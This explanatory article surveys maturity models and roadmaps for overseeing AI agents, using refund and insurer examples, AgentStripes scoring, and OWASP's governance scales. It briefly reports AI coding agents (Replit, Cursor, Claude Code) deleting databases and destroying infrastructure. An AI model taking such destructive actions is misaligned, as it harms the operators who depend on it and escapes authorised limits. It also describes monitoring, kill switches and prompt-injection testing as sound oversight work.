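# Maturity models and staged roadmaps for overseeing AI agents

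## What are maturity models, staged roadmaps and conformance requirements?

Maturity models and staged roadmaps are management tools for improving an organisation's practice step by step. A maturity model is a scale of levels, from improvised to rigorous, on which an organisation rates how it works. A staged roadmap is a list of improvements, each with a test of completion and either a target date or a trigger. The best-known maturity model came out of US military software buying in the late 1980s. Organisations that build or run AI agents now use both tools to improve how people oversee those agents. Both are usually voluntary. Unlike either tool, a conformance requirement is a condition, set by a law, a contract or a certifiable standard, that an organisation either meets or fails.

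Suppose a retailer uses AI agents to handle refunds. An agent reads the complaint, interprets the returns policy, sends the money and closes the case within seconds. ITWeb's *When AI starts making decisions, who is accountable?* describes a similar hypothetical, in which the finance department later discovers that the purchase fell outside the refund window and the customer never returned the item. One such refund costs little, but agents work fast, and many small refunds can add up to a large loss. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes a case at a large US retailer where an employee automated customer emails and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The story is an anecdote from an interested party, a vice president at a company that sells employee-monitoring software.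 Managers at a retailer with refund agents have to decide how closely to watch them this year, while they handle small claims, and next year, when the firm would like them to handle bigger ones.

An AI agent here means an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. If software only recommends a refund, someone can catch an error before the refund is paid, but an agent may already have sent the money. Agent oversight is the set of practices people use to know which agents exist, limit and approve what they do, watch them, stop them and learn from their failures. For the retailer, that means a list of its refund agents, a cap on what each may pay out, a manager who reviews disputed claims, a log, and a named person who can suspend an agent. ITWeb adds that the payment system itself has to enforce the cap, because an instruction to the agent offers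 little protection if the payment system will let it overspend.

Few firms can even assume that a named person is responsible for an agent's errors. In a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders, which Entrepreneur also covers, about a quarter would hold the employee using the agent responsible for a serious error, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* reports that 75% of 3,221 executives at large organisations in Europe and the Gulf expected agents to have some decision-making autonomy by 2027, while 37% considered their governance designed to scale with the agents. That gap is wide, although the figures are executives' impressions and IBM, which commissioned the survey, sells consulting on the subject.

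### Three answers to the refund problem

With a maturity model, the retailer would start by rating its current oversight. At a low level, whether anyone checks a strange refund depends on who is on shift. At a higher level, every refund agent runs under the same written limits and has a named owner. Higher still, the retailer measures how often its agents pay out wrongly and uses that evidence to adjust the limits. The rating shows managers roughly where they stand and what to work on next, but it doesn't set a deadline or establish whether agents should be issuing refunds at all.

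A staged roadmap sets deadlines. The retailer might commit that by March its payment system will block any refund above $50 that lacks a manager's approval, and that by September it will cap total daily refunds across all agents. A third commitment could have a trigger instead of a date, such as requiring the team to demonstrate that it can suspend every agent within five minutes before any agent handles claims above $200. Someone can check whether each commitment has been met, but a firm can meet them all and still be bad at things the roadmap leaves out.

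Conformance requirements apply whatever the retailer has planned. Australian consumer law gives shoppers set remedies for faulty goods, and Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* explains that a business whose chatbot wrongly denies a shopper a remedy may be engaging in misleading conduct, which carries penalties. In Canada, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay, and in February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered it to give him 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees, as PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts. The ruling is not settled law for every chatbot, because International Business Times Australia's *AI Safety for Business* points out that this small-claims tribunal's rulings apply only to the parties before it. The case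 still shows how a conformance requirement works, since the tribunal decided whether the airline owed the customer money rather than placing it on a scale of better and worse practice.

### The cycle behind continuous improvement

Both voluntary tools rest on an older idea from factory quality control: plan a change, make it, check its effect, correct the practice, and go round again. Engineers call this plan-do-check-act, or the Shewhart cycle, after Walter Shewhart, who set out the principles of statistical quality control in the 1930s. Watts Humphrey, who brought the idea to software management, called it the foundation of process improvement work. Humphrey (1992), in *Introduction to Software Process Improvement*, breaks it down as follows:

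1. Plan: define the problem and set an objective for improvement.
2. Do: identify possible causes, establish a baseline and test a change.
3. Check: collect data and evaluate it.
4. Act: make the change part of the system and determine whether it works there.

Suppose the retailer's problem is refunds for goods that customers never sent back, and its objective is to halve them. It first counts how many occur in an ordinary month, because without that baseline it couldn't tell an improvement from a quiet month. It suspects the bad refunds happen because the agents cannot see the warehouse's records, so it gives the agents in one region access. After another month, it compares that region's count with the region's own baseline and with the other regions' counts. If bad refunds have fallen, the team gives every agent access and keeps counting. Otherwise, it looks for another cause.

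A maturity model helps a firm choose which practice to put through this cycle next, and a roadmap sets when to do it. The cycle is slow. Humphrey noted that manufacturers had typically taken 10 to 20 years to develop and adopt effective process methods, and he thought software organisations could easily take as long.

### A tool for judging contractors

Most maturity scales descend from the Capability Maturity Model, which began because the US Department of Defense was buying a great deal of software and getting it late. Humphrey cited an unpublished review of 17 major defence software contracts in which no project finished on time. The average schedule was 28 months and the average delay was 20 months.

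The department set up the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1984. Two years later the Air Force asked the institute for a consistent way to identify the most capable contractors, and Humphrey's group took on the work with the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation. The quality consultant Philip Crosby had already published a grid of five stages through which companies adopt quality practices, and Humphrey's colleagues at IBM, his previous employer, had adapted it to software. The institute combined this work with the ideas of Shewhart and W. Edwards Deming, who had taught statistical process control to Japanese industry after the war.

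The five levels appeared in June 1987 in *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987), along with the steps for getting from each to the next. A procedure for rating contractors followed in September, in *A Method for Assessing the Software Engineering Capability of Contractors* (Humphrey, Sweet and colleagues, 1987). It used a yes-or-no questionnaire and called for a trained team to visit each bidder and request evidence for the answers. The report also advised buyers to write a contractor's improvement plans into the contract where those plans mattered to the purchase, so a staged roadmap could become a conformance requirement from the start.

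Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993) complained in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* that people too often mistook the questionnaire for the model itself. Their version describes the practices behind each level at length and is the clearest account of what the levels are supposed to mean.

### The five levels

Paulk and colleagues define process maturity as the extent to which a process is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective". Each level adds something the organisation could not reliably do before.

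**Level 1 (Initial)** has no entry requirements, so every organisation starts there. Organisations at this level often produce software that works, though late and over budget, but they rely on talented individuals and lose the ability when those people leave. Managers can see the requirements that go in and the product that comes out, but not the work in between. Humphrey's test was to watch the organisation in a crisis. If it drops its procedures and goes back to just coding and testing, it is at level 1, however many procedures it has on paper.

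**Level 2, Repeatable.** The organisation can repeat an earlier success on a similar project. Its managers track costs, schedules and changes to requirements, and they base new plans on how past projects went. They can see how the work is going at set milestones. The weakness is that the organisation relies on experience from similar projects. Humphrey warned that a new technology, a new kind of product or a reorganisation could make this experience useless, and that people tend not to realise this because things have been going well. A retailer that replaces the AI model inside its refund agents may face much the same problem.

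**Level 3, Defined.** One documented standard process covers the whole organisation, and each project tailors it. A dedicated group maintains the process, and staff get training in it. Good practice therefore no longer depends on which team runs a project, and people outside the project can quickly get accurate information about its status. The organisation will probably stick to its process in a crisis, but it still has little data on whether the process works.

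**Level 4, Managed.** The organisation sets numerical goals for quality, measures its work in the same way across projects, and can predict results within known limits. It can also tell when a result falls outside ordinary variation and look for the cause.

At **Level 5, Optimizing**, the organisation can change its process and know what effect the change had. Humphrey used bug fixing as an example. By his rule of thumb, finding and fixing a bug took one to four working hours through code inspection and 15 to 20 through testing. An organisation with such figures for its own work can move effort from testing to inspection and then check how much time it saved. It also traces defects to their causes to prevent the same kind from recurring.

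Paulk and colleagues called levels 4 and 5 of this scale "relatively unknown territory" for software and said they had defined them largely by analogy with other industries. They expected that moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and that each later step would take around two. If agent oversight moves at a similar pace, the retailer's "this year and next" is enough time for about one step.

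### What the form assumes

Anyone who uses a maturity model accepts two claims, usually without examining them. The first is that better process yields better results. Humphrey and colleagues took as a premise that the quality of a software product depends in large part on the quality of the process that created it. Paulk and colleagues turned this into predictions that, as an organisation matures, its average result will move closer to its target, its results will vary less around the target, and the targets themselves will improve, with lower costs and shorter schedules. There is a separate empirical literature on whether software organisations saw these improvements.

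The other claim is that practices build on one another in a known order. Code reviews do little good if the team abandons them whenever a deadline looms, so management discipline comes first. Measurements mean little across projects that all work differently, so a common process comes before measurement. When the measurements are noisy, nobody can tell whether a change helped, so control comes before optimisation. Paulk and colleagues concluded that skipping levels is counterproductive, but they accepted that a level 1 organisation could benefit from individual practices at higher levels, such as peer review (level 3) or even trying out new technologies (level 5).

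Maturity levels may be harder to apply to AI agents than to software development. Humphrey had some experience to draw on when he ordered the software levels. He based them on the phases through which real software organisations had passed, and by mid-1987 his group had tried the method on about 35 projects in ten organisations. Agent oversight has a far shorter history, so anyone who ranks its practices today is largely guessing. Some practices are also needed from the start. The retailer needs a way to suspend its agents on the first day, whatever its level. Results are harder to judge too, because everyone can see when a software project is late, but a firm that has gone a year without a disastrous agent failure may have good oversight or may have been lucky. Even for ordinary software, Humphrey reported that his team found the technology changing too fast for any fixed criteria to stay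 valid for long.

### Other scales that use the word "level"

Discussions of AI agents use many numbered levels, most of which do not measure maturity. The 1987 contractor method placed process maturity and the quality of a contractor's tools on separate axes, because an organisation can own modern tools and still run chaotic projects. For AI agents, maturity likewise needs to be distinguished from three other scales.

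| Scale | What people rate | What a higher level means | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity | The organisation's practice | More rigorous and consistent oversight | Every refund agent has an owner, limits and a log |
| Autonomy | The agent's freedom to act | Less human involvement in each action | The agent pays claims where it once drafted replies |
| Capability or risk | The AI model | More ability, or more potential for harm | A newer model can plan longer and use more tools |
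| Security | The defences around a system | Resistance to stronger attackers | A thief cannot take over the agent's payment access |

Autonomy causes the most confusion because a rise in it looks like progress. A retailer that lets its agents pay refunds without review has given them more autonomy without improving its oversight, which, if anything, now falls further short of what is needed. Capability can also rise without any improvement in a company's own practices, as when it adopts a stronger model from its supplier.

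Security levels are the closest to maturity levels, since both concern what an organisation does. But security levels are measured against an opponent, from a casual intruder to a state intelligence service, and a firm with tidy, well-documented procedures may still be breached by a skilled attacker. Strong security also does little to prevent the failure in the retailer's case, where the agent uses its own valid access to pay the wrong person and no attacker is involved.

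A firm can tie these scales together. The retailer could bar its agents from handling larger claims until its monitoring reaches a stated maturity level, or return them to small claims after a change of model until staff have tested the new model. For such rules to work, it has to rate the agent, the model and its own oversight separately.

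## How does an assessment turn oversight practice into a level?

An assessment reduces many everyday habits to a few numbers. Assessors choose the domains to rate, define the practices in each, describe what each rating means, collect evidence, assign ratings, combine them and report the result. A different judgement at any of these steps can change the level.

An imaginary insurer runs 40 AI agents. Thirty sort mail and draft letters, and the other ten settle claims and pay customers. The managers want to let the claims agents make larger payments, and they have decided that this requires level 3 oversight on a five-level scale like the one for software.

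### Domains, practices and descriptions

The insurer's assessors choose six domains: inventory, permissions, approval of consequential actions, logging, monitoring and incident response. In each domain they list practices specific enough for a stranger to check, such as "Every payment leaves a record of the agent, the claim and the amount" rather than "We keep good logs," which is too vague.

They then write a description for each rating, so that two assessors who see the same facts should arrive at the same number. For approval of consequential actions, the descriptions might read as follows:

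| Rating | Approval of consequential actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whether anyone approves a large payment depends on the team and the day |
| 2 | Each team lists the payments that need approval, and the payment system blocks them until a named person approves |
| 3 | One approval standard covers every agent in the company |
| 4 | The insurer measures how often approvers catch wrong payments |
| 5 | The insurer uses those figures to change the limits, then checks the effect |

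*GÉANT Software Maturity Model* (Stanisavljevic, Walter et al., 2019) proposes a much cruder scale, with three ratings, for the software teams of GÉANT, a collaboration of national research and education networks. A team gets 0 for something it doesn't do, 1 for something it does but hasn't written down, and 2 for a written, established practice. Assessors can apply such a scale quickly, but it mostly measures how formal a practice is, and a formal practice may still work badly.

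### Evidence

An assessor has several ways to check whether the insurer's payment system blocks unapproved payments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight assessment process guide*, which covers eight basic defences against hackers, sorts evidence into four grades. In the insurer's case, submitting a test payment above the limit to see whether the system stops it would be excellent evidence. Reading the system's live settings would be good evidence, a screenshot of them would be fair, and a policy document or a manager's assurance would be poor.

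The Australian Signals Directorate also has assessors record "no visibility", rather than "ineffective", when they could not see enough of a control to judge it. If the insurer won't let anyone examine its payment system, the assessors don't know whether the block works, so they can't call it ineffective or give credit for it.

The US Department of Energy's *C2M2 Self-Evaluation Guide* describes a lighter procedure, which energy companies use to rate their own cybersecurity. The people who do the work meet for about a day with a neutral facilitator, go through the practices in ten domains, and agree on whether the company has implemented each one fully, largely, partially or not at all. Only what is in place that day counts, so a control due next month does not count, nor does a disaster recovery plan that is too old to use. The workshop is cheap and gets colleagues talking. But much of the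 evidence comes from people describing their own work, which would count as poor evidence under the Australian guide, and staff may flatter their employer.

### Three ways to combine the ratings

After collecting their evidence, the assessors give the insurer these ratings:

| Domain | Rating | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 3 | One register lists all 40 agents and their owners |
| Permissions | 3 | One written standard limits what each agent can reach |
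| Approval of consequential actions | 1 | Some claims handlers check large payments and others wave them through |
| Logging | 4 | Every action leaves a record, and staff measure gaps in the records |
| Monitoring | 3 | Staff watch all agents under the same procedure |
| Incident response | 4 | The insurer times its drills against a target |

If the level is the mean of the scores, the insurer gets (3 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 6 = 3.0, so it has reached level 3 and the claims agents may pay larger sums. If the level is the minimum of the same scores, the insurer is at level 1 and the agents may not.

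The choice matters because strength in one domain cannot always make up for weakness in another. Suppose a claims agent misreads a policy and sends 80,000 euros to the wrong person. The log will record the payment perfectly, monitoring may flag it the next morning, and a well-drilled team will start trying to recover the money. But all of this happens after the money has gone, and the only domain that could have stopped the payment is rated 1. Averaging the ratings lets good records of a bad payment make up for the failure to prevent it. Stanisavljevic and colleagues call averaging the "compensatory" method and acknowledge this side effect.

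The mean also gives managers a poor incentive. Raising logging from 4 to 5 may be easier than raising approval from 1 to 2, but either change lifts the mean to 3.17. Weighting the domains only partly fixes this. If approval counts three times as much as any other domain, the insurer's mean falls to 2.5. The insurer can still return to 3.0 without improving approval, by adding one point in each of four other domains.

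The minimum avoids this problem but ignores progress outside the weakest domain, so the insurer could reach 5 in every other domain and still be at 1. It is also sensitive to rating errors. Suppose an organisation deserves a 3 in all six domains, and assessors have a one in ten chance of rating any domain a point too low. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one lowers the minimum to 2 is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%, whereas each error lowers the mean by only a sixth of a point. Adding more domains makes a wrong minimum more likely.

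A cumulative rule works on individual practices instead of finished ratings. It assigns the highest level for which all practices at that level and below are in place. The US Department of Energy applies this rule within each domain and counts a practice as in place if the company has implemented it fully or largely. In its sample results, the company has only partially implemented some level 1 practices in two of the ten domains, so both domains are at level 0 whatever the company does at higher levels. The Australian Signals Directorate also doesn't let an organisation claim its target level if any control is ineffective, and it tells assessors not to start on level 2 until an assessment has established level 1.

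The insurer's assessors used a cumulative rule inside each domain too. Even if the insurer had bought a dashboard that measures approvers' performance, a level 4 practice, its approval rating would remain 1 until the payment system blocked unapproved payments. For the company as a whole, a cumulative rule gives the same level as taking the lowest domain rating, since level 2 requires the level 2 practices of all six domains. The two rules diverge if assessors rate each domain by averaging its practices or by general impression.

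Some cumulative rules are looser. *A Digital Game Maturity Model (DGMM)* (2017), written for game developers, places an organisation at a level when 80% of the statements at that level apply to it. Suppose the insurer's approval domain had five practices at level 2: a list of payments that need approval, a named approver for each, training for approvers, a record of every decision, and a payment system that blocks anything unapproved. The insurer would reach level 2 with only the first four in place, which is exactly 80%. That tolerance is reasonable where the practices are roughly equal in importance, but here the missing practice is the only one that physically stops an unapproved payment.

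The same problem comes up before anyone combines domains, because the insurer's 40 agents differ. Suppose staff check the letters from the 30 drafting agents under one standard, which merits a 3 for approval, while approval for the ten claims agents merits a 1. Averaging over agents would rate approval at 2.5, even though every agent that can pay anyone is at 1. The insurer's assessors rated approval at 1. For companies with several lines of business, the US Department of Energy lists the lowest level, the simple average and a weighted average as options, but warns that any single score may mislead when the parts differ a lot. It prefers separate assessments where parts of a company manage security differently.

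### Gates and profiles

A gate is more selective than the minimum. The insurer could keep its mean but add a rule that its overall level cannot exceed 1 while approval is below 3. Its level would then be min(3, 1) = 1, but weaknesses in the other domains could still average out. Whoever designs the gates has to state openly which failures other strengths cannot offset and what threshold each gate uses.

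Stanisavljevic and colleagues offer a version of this as an alternative to their compensatory method. Assessors score basic and advanced goals separately, and a team that scores below 50 out of 100 on the basic goals stays at the lowest level regardless of its advanced score.

When a level has strict requirements, organisations face pressure to seek exceptions. The Australian Signals Directorate allows an exception if someone with authority approves it for no more than a year and the organisation puts strong substitute controls in place. In one of its examples, an organisation could not patch a low-risk server. It could still reach its target level because it assigned an owner for the risk, added controls and planned to retire the server within two months. In another example, an organisation left multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) switched off on a cloud service,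 partly because it expected users to complain. It could not claim the level because it had simply accepted the risk.

The insurer could also report a profile, which gives each domain its own level and no overall one, so readers can see the 1 beside the 4s. Stanisavljevic and colleagues chose this form partly to discourage people from ranking teams against each other. A profile also makes it easier to set different targets for different domains. The US Department of Energy observes that organisations often aim for the top level everywhere, which can cost more than it is worth. If the insurer decides that 3 is enough in every domain, it should stop improving its logs and work on approval. But managers can't tell from a profile alone whether to let the claims agents pay out more. They still need a gate, such as a minimum rating for approval before any agent handles larger claims.

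### AgentStripes

Naik, Poudel and colleagues at Algen.AI, a company in Bengaluru, India, published *AgentStripes* in October 2026. It combines a weighted mean, gates and graded evidence in one system. AgentStripes rates one released version of an agent, not the organisation that builds or runs it. A release earns from 0 to 7 "stripes".

Assessors rate 40 capabilities in 12 areas from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Examples are that a run cannot continue without limit, that failures come to light, and that actions with real-world effect wait for a person's approval or are constrained in some other way. A separate grade records how the assessors know, and each grade of evidence carries a credit:

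| Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|
| E0: assessors could not assess it | 0 |
| E1: documentation | 0.50 |
| E2: code or configuration | 0.70 (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could show) |
| E3: the developer's own runs, after an integrity check | 0.85 |
| E4: a published test suite that anyone can re-run | 0.95 |
| E5a: the assessor's own tests | 1.00 |
| E5b: tests by someone independent of both developer and assessor | 1.00 |

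Each capability then earns (rating ÷ 3) × credit. An approval step rated 2 on the basis of code earns 2/3 × 0.70 = 0.47. A strong mechanism that exists only in documentation earns slightly more, 3/3 × 0.50 = 0.50. The overall score, out of 100, is a weighted mean of these figures, with each capability weighted 3, 2 or 1 according to how much harm a weakness in it could do. Every 12.5 points earn one stripe.

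Three gates can hold a release below the level that its score has earned:

| Gate | What the release needs | Most stripes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Basics | A rating of at least 1 for documented purpose, instructions for running it, clear tool descriptions and protected passwords and keys | 0 |
| Safety | A rating of at least 2 for bounded runs, reporting of failures, separation of outside text from instructions, control of consequential actions, protected passwords and keys, and isolation of any code the agent runs | 1 |
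| Demonstration | Evidence from actual runs for the safety behaviours (the safety items above, apart from passwords and keys) | 2 |

The developer's own runs raise the last limit to four stripes. Results that anyone can reproduce, or that the assessor obtains in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), raise it to six, and only fully independent testing raises it to seven. Naik and colleagues explain the demonstration gate with the example of an approval step that is present in the code but switched off by a setting in production, which only a run would reveal. An agent that earned top marks on every capability from a reading of its code alone would score about 71, enough for five stripes, but the gate would limit it to two.

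Evidence from runs must also meet a standard. To show that an agent keeps outside text separate from its instructions, testers must use at least 20 attacks that the developer has not seen, each hidden in material the agent reads. They run each attack at least five times, and the agent must never take a consequential action on an injected instruction.

If assessors cannot check a gate capability, AgentStripes reports the level as undetermined and gives a range. The lower end, which is the headline result, counts the capability as failed, and the upper end ignores it. Naik and colleagues require assessors to report the range, the strength of the evidence and who carried out the assessment alongside the stripe count. The result lapses when the developer releases a new version.

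### The trial on 30 repositories

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 popular public repositories of agent code written in Python. Three instances of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet acted as judges and rated each release using at most 90,000 characters selected from its code and documentation. A program checked that the passages they quoted existed. Nobody ran the agents, so by design no release could earn more than two stripes.

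Eighteen releases received a definite level, 17 of them one stripe and one of them two. The other 12 were undetermined, each time because the judges needed material that was in the repository but missing from the selection they saw. Those 12 results therefore reflect the assessment and not the agents. The safety gate was the most common obstacle. The judges rated 16 releases below 2 for isolating the code that the agent runs, and 15 below 2 for controlling consequential actions. Some frameworks in the sample (toolkits for building agents) offered the missing safeguard but left it off by default.

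A level is of little use if a second assessment gives a different one. When a new panel of judges saw the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In an earlier comparison, the panel changed and so did the files selected from most repositories, and only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.79 for the comparison with the same evidence and 0.09 for the earlier one.

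The judges were not much less consistent when the panels saw different files. The two panels gave identical ratings to 84% of the capabilities that both rated, against 91% with the same files. Their levels differed mainly because one panel could rate some capabilities that the other could not. A single unseen file can leave a gate undetermined and shift the level, so missing evidence can change the minimum just as a rating error can. A human assessor who chooses which of the insurer's 40 agents to examine may face a similar problem.

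Naik and colleagues also tested how much their own choices affected the levels. When they randomly varied the weights, evidence credits and several other settings 2,000 times, no more than one of the 30 levels changed in any run. Lowering the rating required at the safety gate from 2 to 1 changed 13 levels. The results therefore depended almost entirely on the gates, which the team had set by their own judgement and had not tested against actual harm.

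The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Its authors revised the scoring software three times, and then the rules, after seeing results from these same repositories. Under the earlier rules, four releases had two stripes. All the judges came from one family of models, so they may share the same errors. No human rated anything for comparison, and nobody has yet checked whether the quoted passages support the ratings. Most importantly, no one has validated the levels. The paper says there is so far no evidence that agents with more stripes fail less often, and it proposes a study to test this. Until then, it advises against using levels to approve agents for deployment, certify them or rank them publicly.

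The insurer could still use AgentStripes to see which safeguards a claims agent appears to have before examining it more closely. But results for all 40 agents would not show whether the company's register is complete, whether anyone reads the alerts, or whether staff look at payments before approving them. To find that out, the insurer needs a model that rates organisations.

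## What do the maturity models written for AI agents ask for?

Researchers and security bodies published several maturity models for AI agents in 2026. The models agree fairly well that an organisation should first find its agents, make someone responsible for them, and write down what they are allowed to do. They differ on how soon it needs a way to stop them. So far, the main evidence that higher maturity levels prevent failures comes from computer simulations.

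### Agent sprawl and the NIST framework

Acharya (2026), in *Governing the Agentic Enterprise*, proposes the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model, which has five levels and covers twelve domains. It is a response to "agent sprawl", the spread of redundant, conflicting and ungoverned agents through a business. Acharya sorts sprawl into five patterns and attaches a model of its costs to each. At the insurer they might look like this:

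- **Functional duplication:** two departments each build an agent to sort the same mail.
- **Shadow agents:** a claims handler connects an agent to the claims system and tells nobody.
- **Orphaned agents:** an agent keeps running after the person responsible for it has left.
- **Permission creep:** a drafting agent gets access to payments for a one-week project and keeps it.
- **Unmonitored delegation chains:** a claims agent hands a task to a second agent, which hands it to a third, and nobody can tell which of them decided to pay.

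The model builds on two general documents about AI: ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The NIST framework divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and covers the whole life of an AI system, but it was not written with agents in mind. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) lists what a hospital would have to add for itself: ways to give each agent an identity, discover agents, authorise their actions while they run, and audit them afterwards. Much of the new material in the agent models fills these gaps.

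Prakash and colleagues offer hospitals a four-level maturity model and a five-layer design called Unified Agent Lifecycle Management (UALM). The layers are a register of agents, a mechanism for settling conflicts between agents, limits on the patient information agents can access and retain, enforcement of rules while agents run, and an orderly way to retire them. The team drew the layers from a selective reading of standards and research, then tried them out in informal conversations with health-care IT and security leaders. This is a reasonable way to produce a first draft, but the choice of layers rests on the team's judgement.

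Naik and colleagues, who are security specialists, describe a model called AI-ZTMM that rates an organisation's control over the AI agents it runs. Its four levels come from the US cybersecurity agency's guide to "zero trust", the principle that a network should trust no user or program by default. Experts have reviewed the model and its designers have checked its coverage against documented attacks on AI systems, but no organisation has applied it.

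### OWASP's two scales

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its maturity model in June 2026 in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), the model has one scale for an organisation's governance and another for the kind of agent it deploys, so a firm can check whether its oversight is good enough for each agent.

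The deployment scale has six tiers. The lowest is shadow AI, which staff adopt without approval. The next five, in ascending order, are assistants that a vendor fully controls, AI platforms connected to the firm's data, agents that staff assemble without writing code, agents that write and execute code, and agents that the firm builds itself. The insurer's drafting agents might be in the second tier and its claims agents in the top one.

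Governance has four levels, numbered from 0 to 3. Their requirements for the three oversight functions that matter most to the insurer are roughly as follows:

| Governance level | Knowing which agents exist | Approving consequential actions | Monitoring and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Unaware and ad hoc | Staff experiment outside any policy | Informal oversight | Minimal logs; ordinary IT incident handling |
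| 1: Experimentation without guardrails | Pilots with single agents or small workflows; diffuse accountability | No defined limits on autonomy and no rule for when to involve a person | Occasional staged attacks; no continuous monitoring |
| 2: Policy-defined, human-in-the-loop | A named owner for governance; lists of AI components and versions | A person must take part in high-impact decisions | Established logs; periodic monitoring |
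| 3: Integrated, continuous oversight | Workflows sorted by risk | Machine-readable policies enforce the rules; autonomy depends on risk | Real-time dashboards; kill switches that can pause agents |

At the launch, Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, one of the report's co-leads, showed a grid of the two scales. Green cells mark governance that matches the deployment, yellow cells mark possible gaps in what the security team can see, and red cells mark agents that have advanced beyond their oversight. "Don't operate in the red cells," Fogel said. According to Infosecurity Magazine, an organisation in a red cell can either invest in controls designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls suffice. For the insurer, the second option could mean letting claims agents prepare payments but having employees send them, which it could arrange much sooner than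 real-time monitoring.

This grid is the most useful idea in any of the models, because it lets the insurer fix a mismatch without moving up a level. The deployment scale is flawed, though, because its lowest tier, "shadow AI", describes what management knows, while the other tiers describe what the agent is. If a claims handler secretly ran an agent that executes code, it would belong in both the lowest tier and the second-highest. A firm that read the scale as a ranking of danger would put that agent at the safe end.

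### Knowing which agents exist

An inventory is early work in every model, but its required contents can differ considerably. At governance level 2, OWASP requires a named owner, such as a chief AI officer, who answers for agent governance as a whole. Prakash and colleagues want an owner for each agent, which is the kind an insurer needs if a claims agent starts misbehaving at night. Their register also records what each agent can do, the limits of its clinical role, and the digital certificate that proves its identity.

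A register also goes out of date, so the retirement layer in the health-care design ties shutting down an agent to removing its credentials. Without that link, a hospital could remove an agent from the register while the agent's password still gave access to patient records. The level descriptions add identity controls and logging at level 2, after a first level at which departments run single-purpose agents in isolation.

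The insurer's register earned a 3, but an assessor who starts from it will check only the agents that somebody entered. Shadow agents aren't in the register, so finding them takes a separate search, for instance of the accounts that have recently used the claims system. John Sotiropoulos, a co-lead of OWASP's project, advises organisations to look first for the most advanced agents in use and to deal with the riskiest workloads before the rest. That is sensible for a firm that can't search everything at once.

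### Approving consequential actions

Approval requirements change the most between levels of the OWASP scale. A level 1 organisation hasn't defined when an agent must stop and ask for approval. At level 2, a person must take part in every high-impact decision. At level 3, software enforces written policies, and how much freedom an agent gets depends on the risk of the task. People therefore move from judging individual payments to setting the rules for approving them.

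This last step may not always improve oversight. If the insurer's approvers are careful and have time, replacing them with a rule that approves any payment below 5,000 euros may let through errors they would have caught, but the rule is probably better if they are approving 400 payments a day without reading them. The level descriptions don't distinguish between these two cases.

In *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, Solozobov (2026) argues that organisations collect logs and assume they can answer any auditor's question from them, which Solozobov calls the container fallacy. Suppose a claims agent sends a payment instruction and a security filter lets it pass. The filter's log shows that it permitted the instruction, but not what the payment system then did or whether anyone with authority had agreed to the payment.

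Three incidents illustrate the gap. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a database. In August 2025 a user of Cursor, a coding tool, reported that its agent had run a destructive command. In February 2026 Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, destroyed cloud infrastructure at DataTalks.Club. According to Solozobov, each destructive action is on record, but no single record establishes under what rules anyone had authorised it.

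The proposed remedy is to check the evidence for one decision at a time. An assessor takes a question that an outsider is entitled to ask and checks whether each relevant property of the decision can be established from the surviving records. A log may be sufficient for one question but useless for another. The eight kinds of property are who acted, on whose authority, within what limits, under which policy, on what basis, involving which data and systems, at what stage in the agent's life, and with how strong a verification.

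Solozobov then combines these verdicts into five levels: ad hoc, process-attested, property-instrumented, sufficiency-tested and continuously attested. Judging by the names, an organisation first vouches for its process, later records the properties, and only then tests whether its records are sufficient to answer real questions. The insurer's logging rating of 4 probably corresponds to the middle of this scale, because its staff measure gaps in the records but nobody has taken a disputed payment and tried to find out who authorised it.

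The method works only after the event and does not block any actions. It also classes an agent's reasoning trace as opaque, so it may provide good evidence of who authorised a payment but little evidence of why the agent proposed it. Solozobov ran the accompanying software on 140 invented scenarios and the three incidents, and recovered between 53.6% and 100% of the required properties. Solozobov presents these figures as a description of how the software behaves and explicitly does not claim them as external validation.

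### Monitoring, with the power to stop

The order of the levels looks wrong here. OWASP's model puts kill switches at level 3, the highest. An organisation at level 2 has policies, an owner, human approval of important decisions and good logs, but it checks on its agents only periodically and may have no quick way to pause them. The insurer, like the retailer with its refund agents, needs to be able to pause its agents quickly from the first day.

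The health-care model has a similar gap. Its level descriptions mention shared access controls and logging at level 2, then policy control at level 3. The kill switch belongs to the fourth layer of the accompanying design, whose layers are meant to be in place together. A hospital that moved through the levels using only their descriptions could put off the kill switch for a long time.

There is a case for placing continuous monitoring late, because few organisations could build everything it requires at the start. Fogel argues that agents act at machine speed and monitoring must keep up. That requires an up-to-date record of each agent's normal behaviour, automatic containment when the agent departs from it, and credentials that expire quickly so that each action can be traced and limited. A simple off switch is much easier to build, and grouping it with the advanced controls at the top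 of the scale obscures that it could come first. The colour grid partly makes up for this, since a firm that lacks the level 3 controls can closely restrict its riskier agents in the meantime.

### Where the models agree, and what their top levels reward

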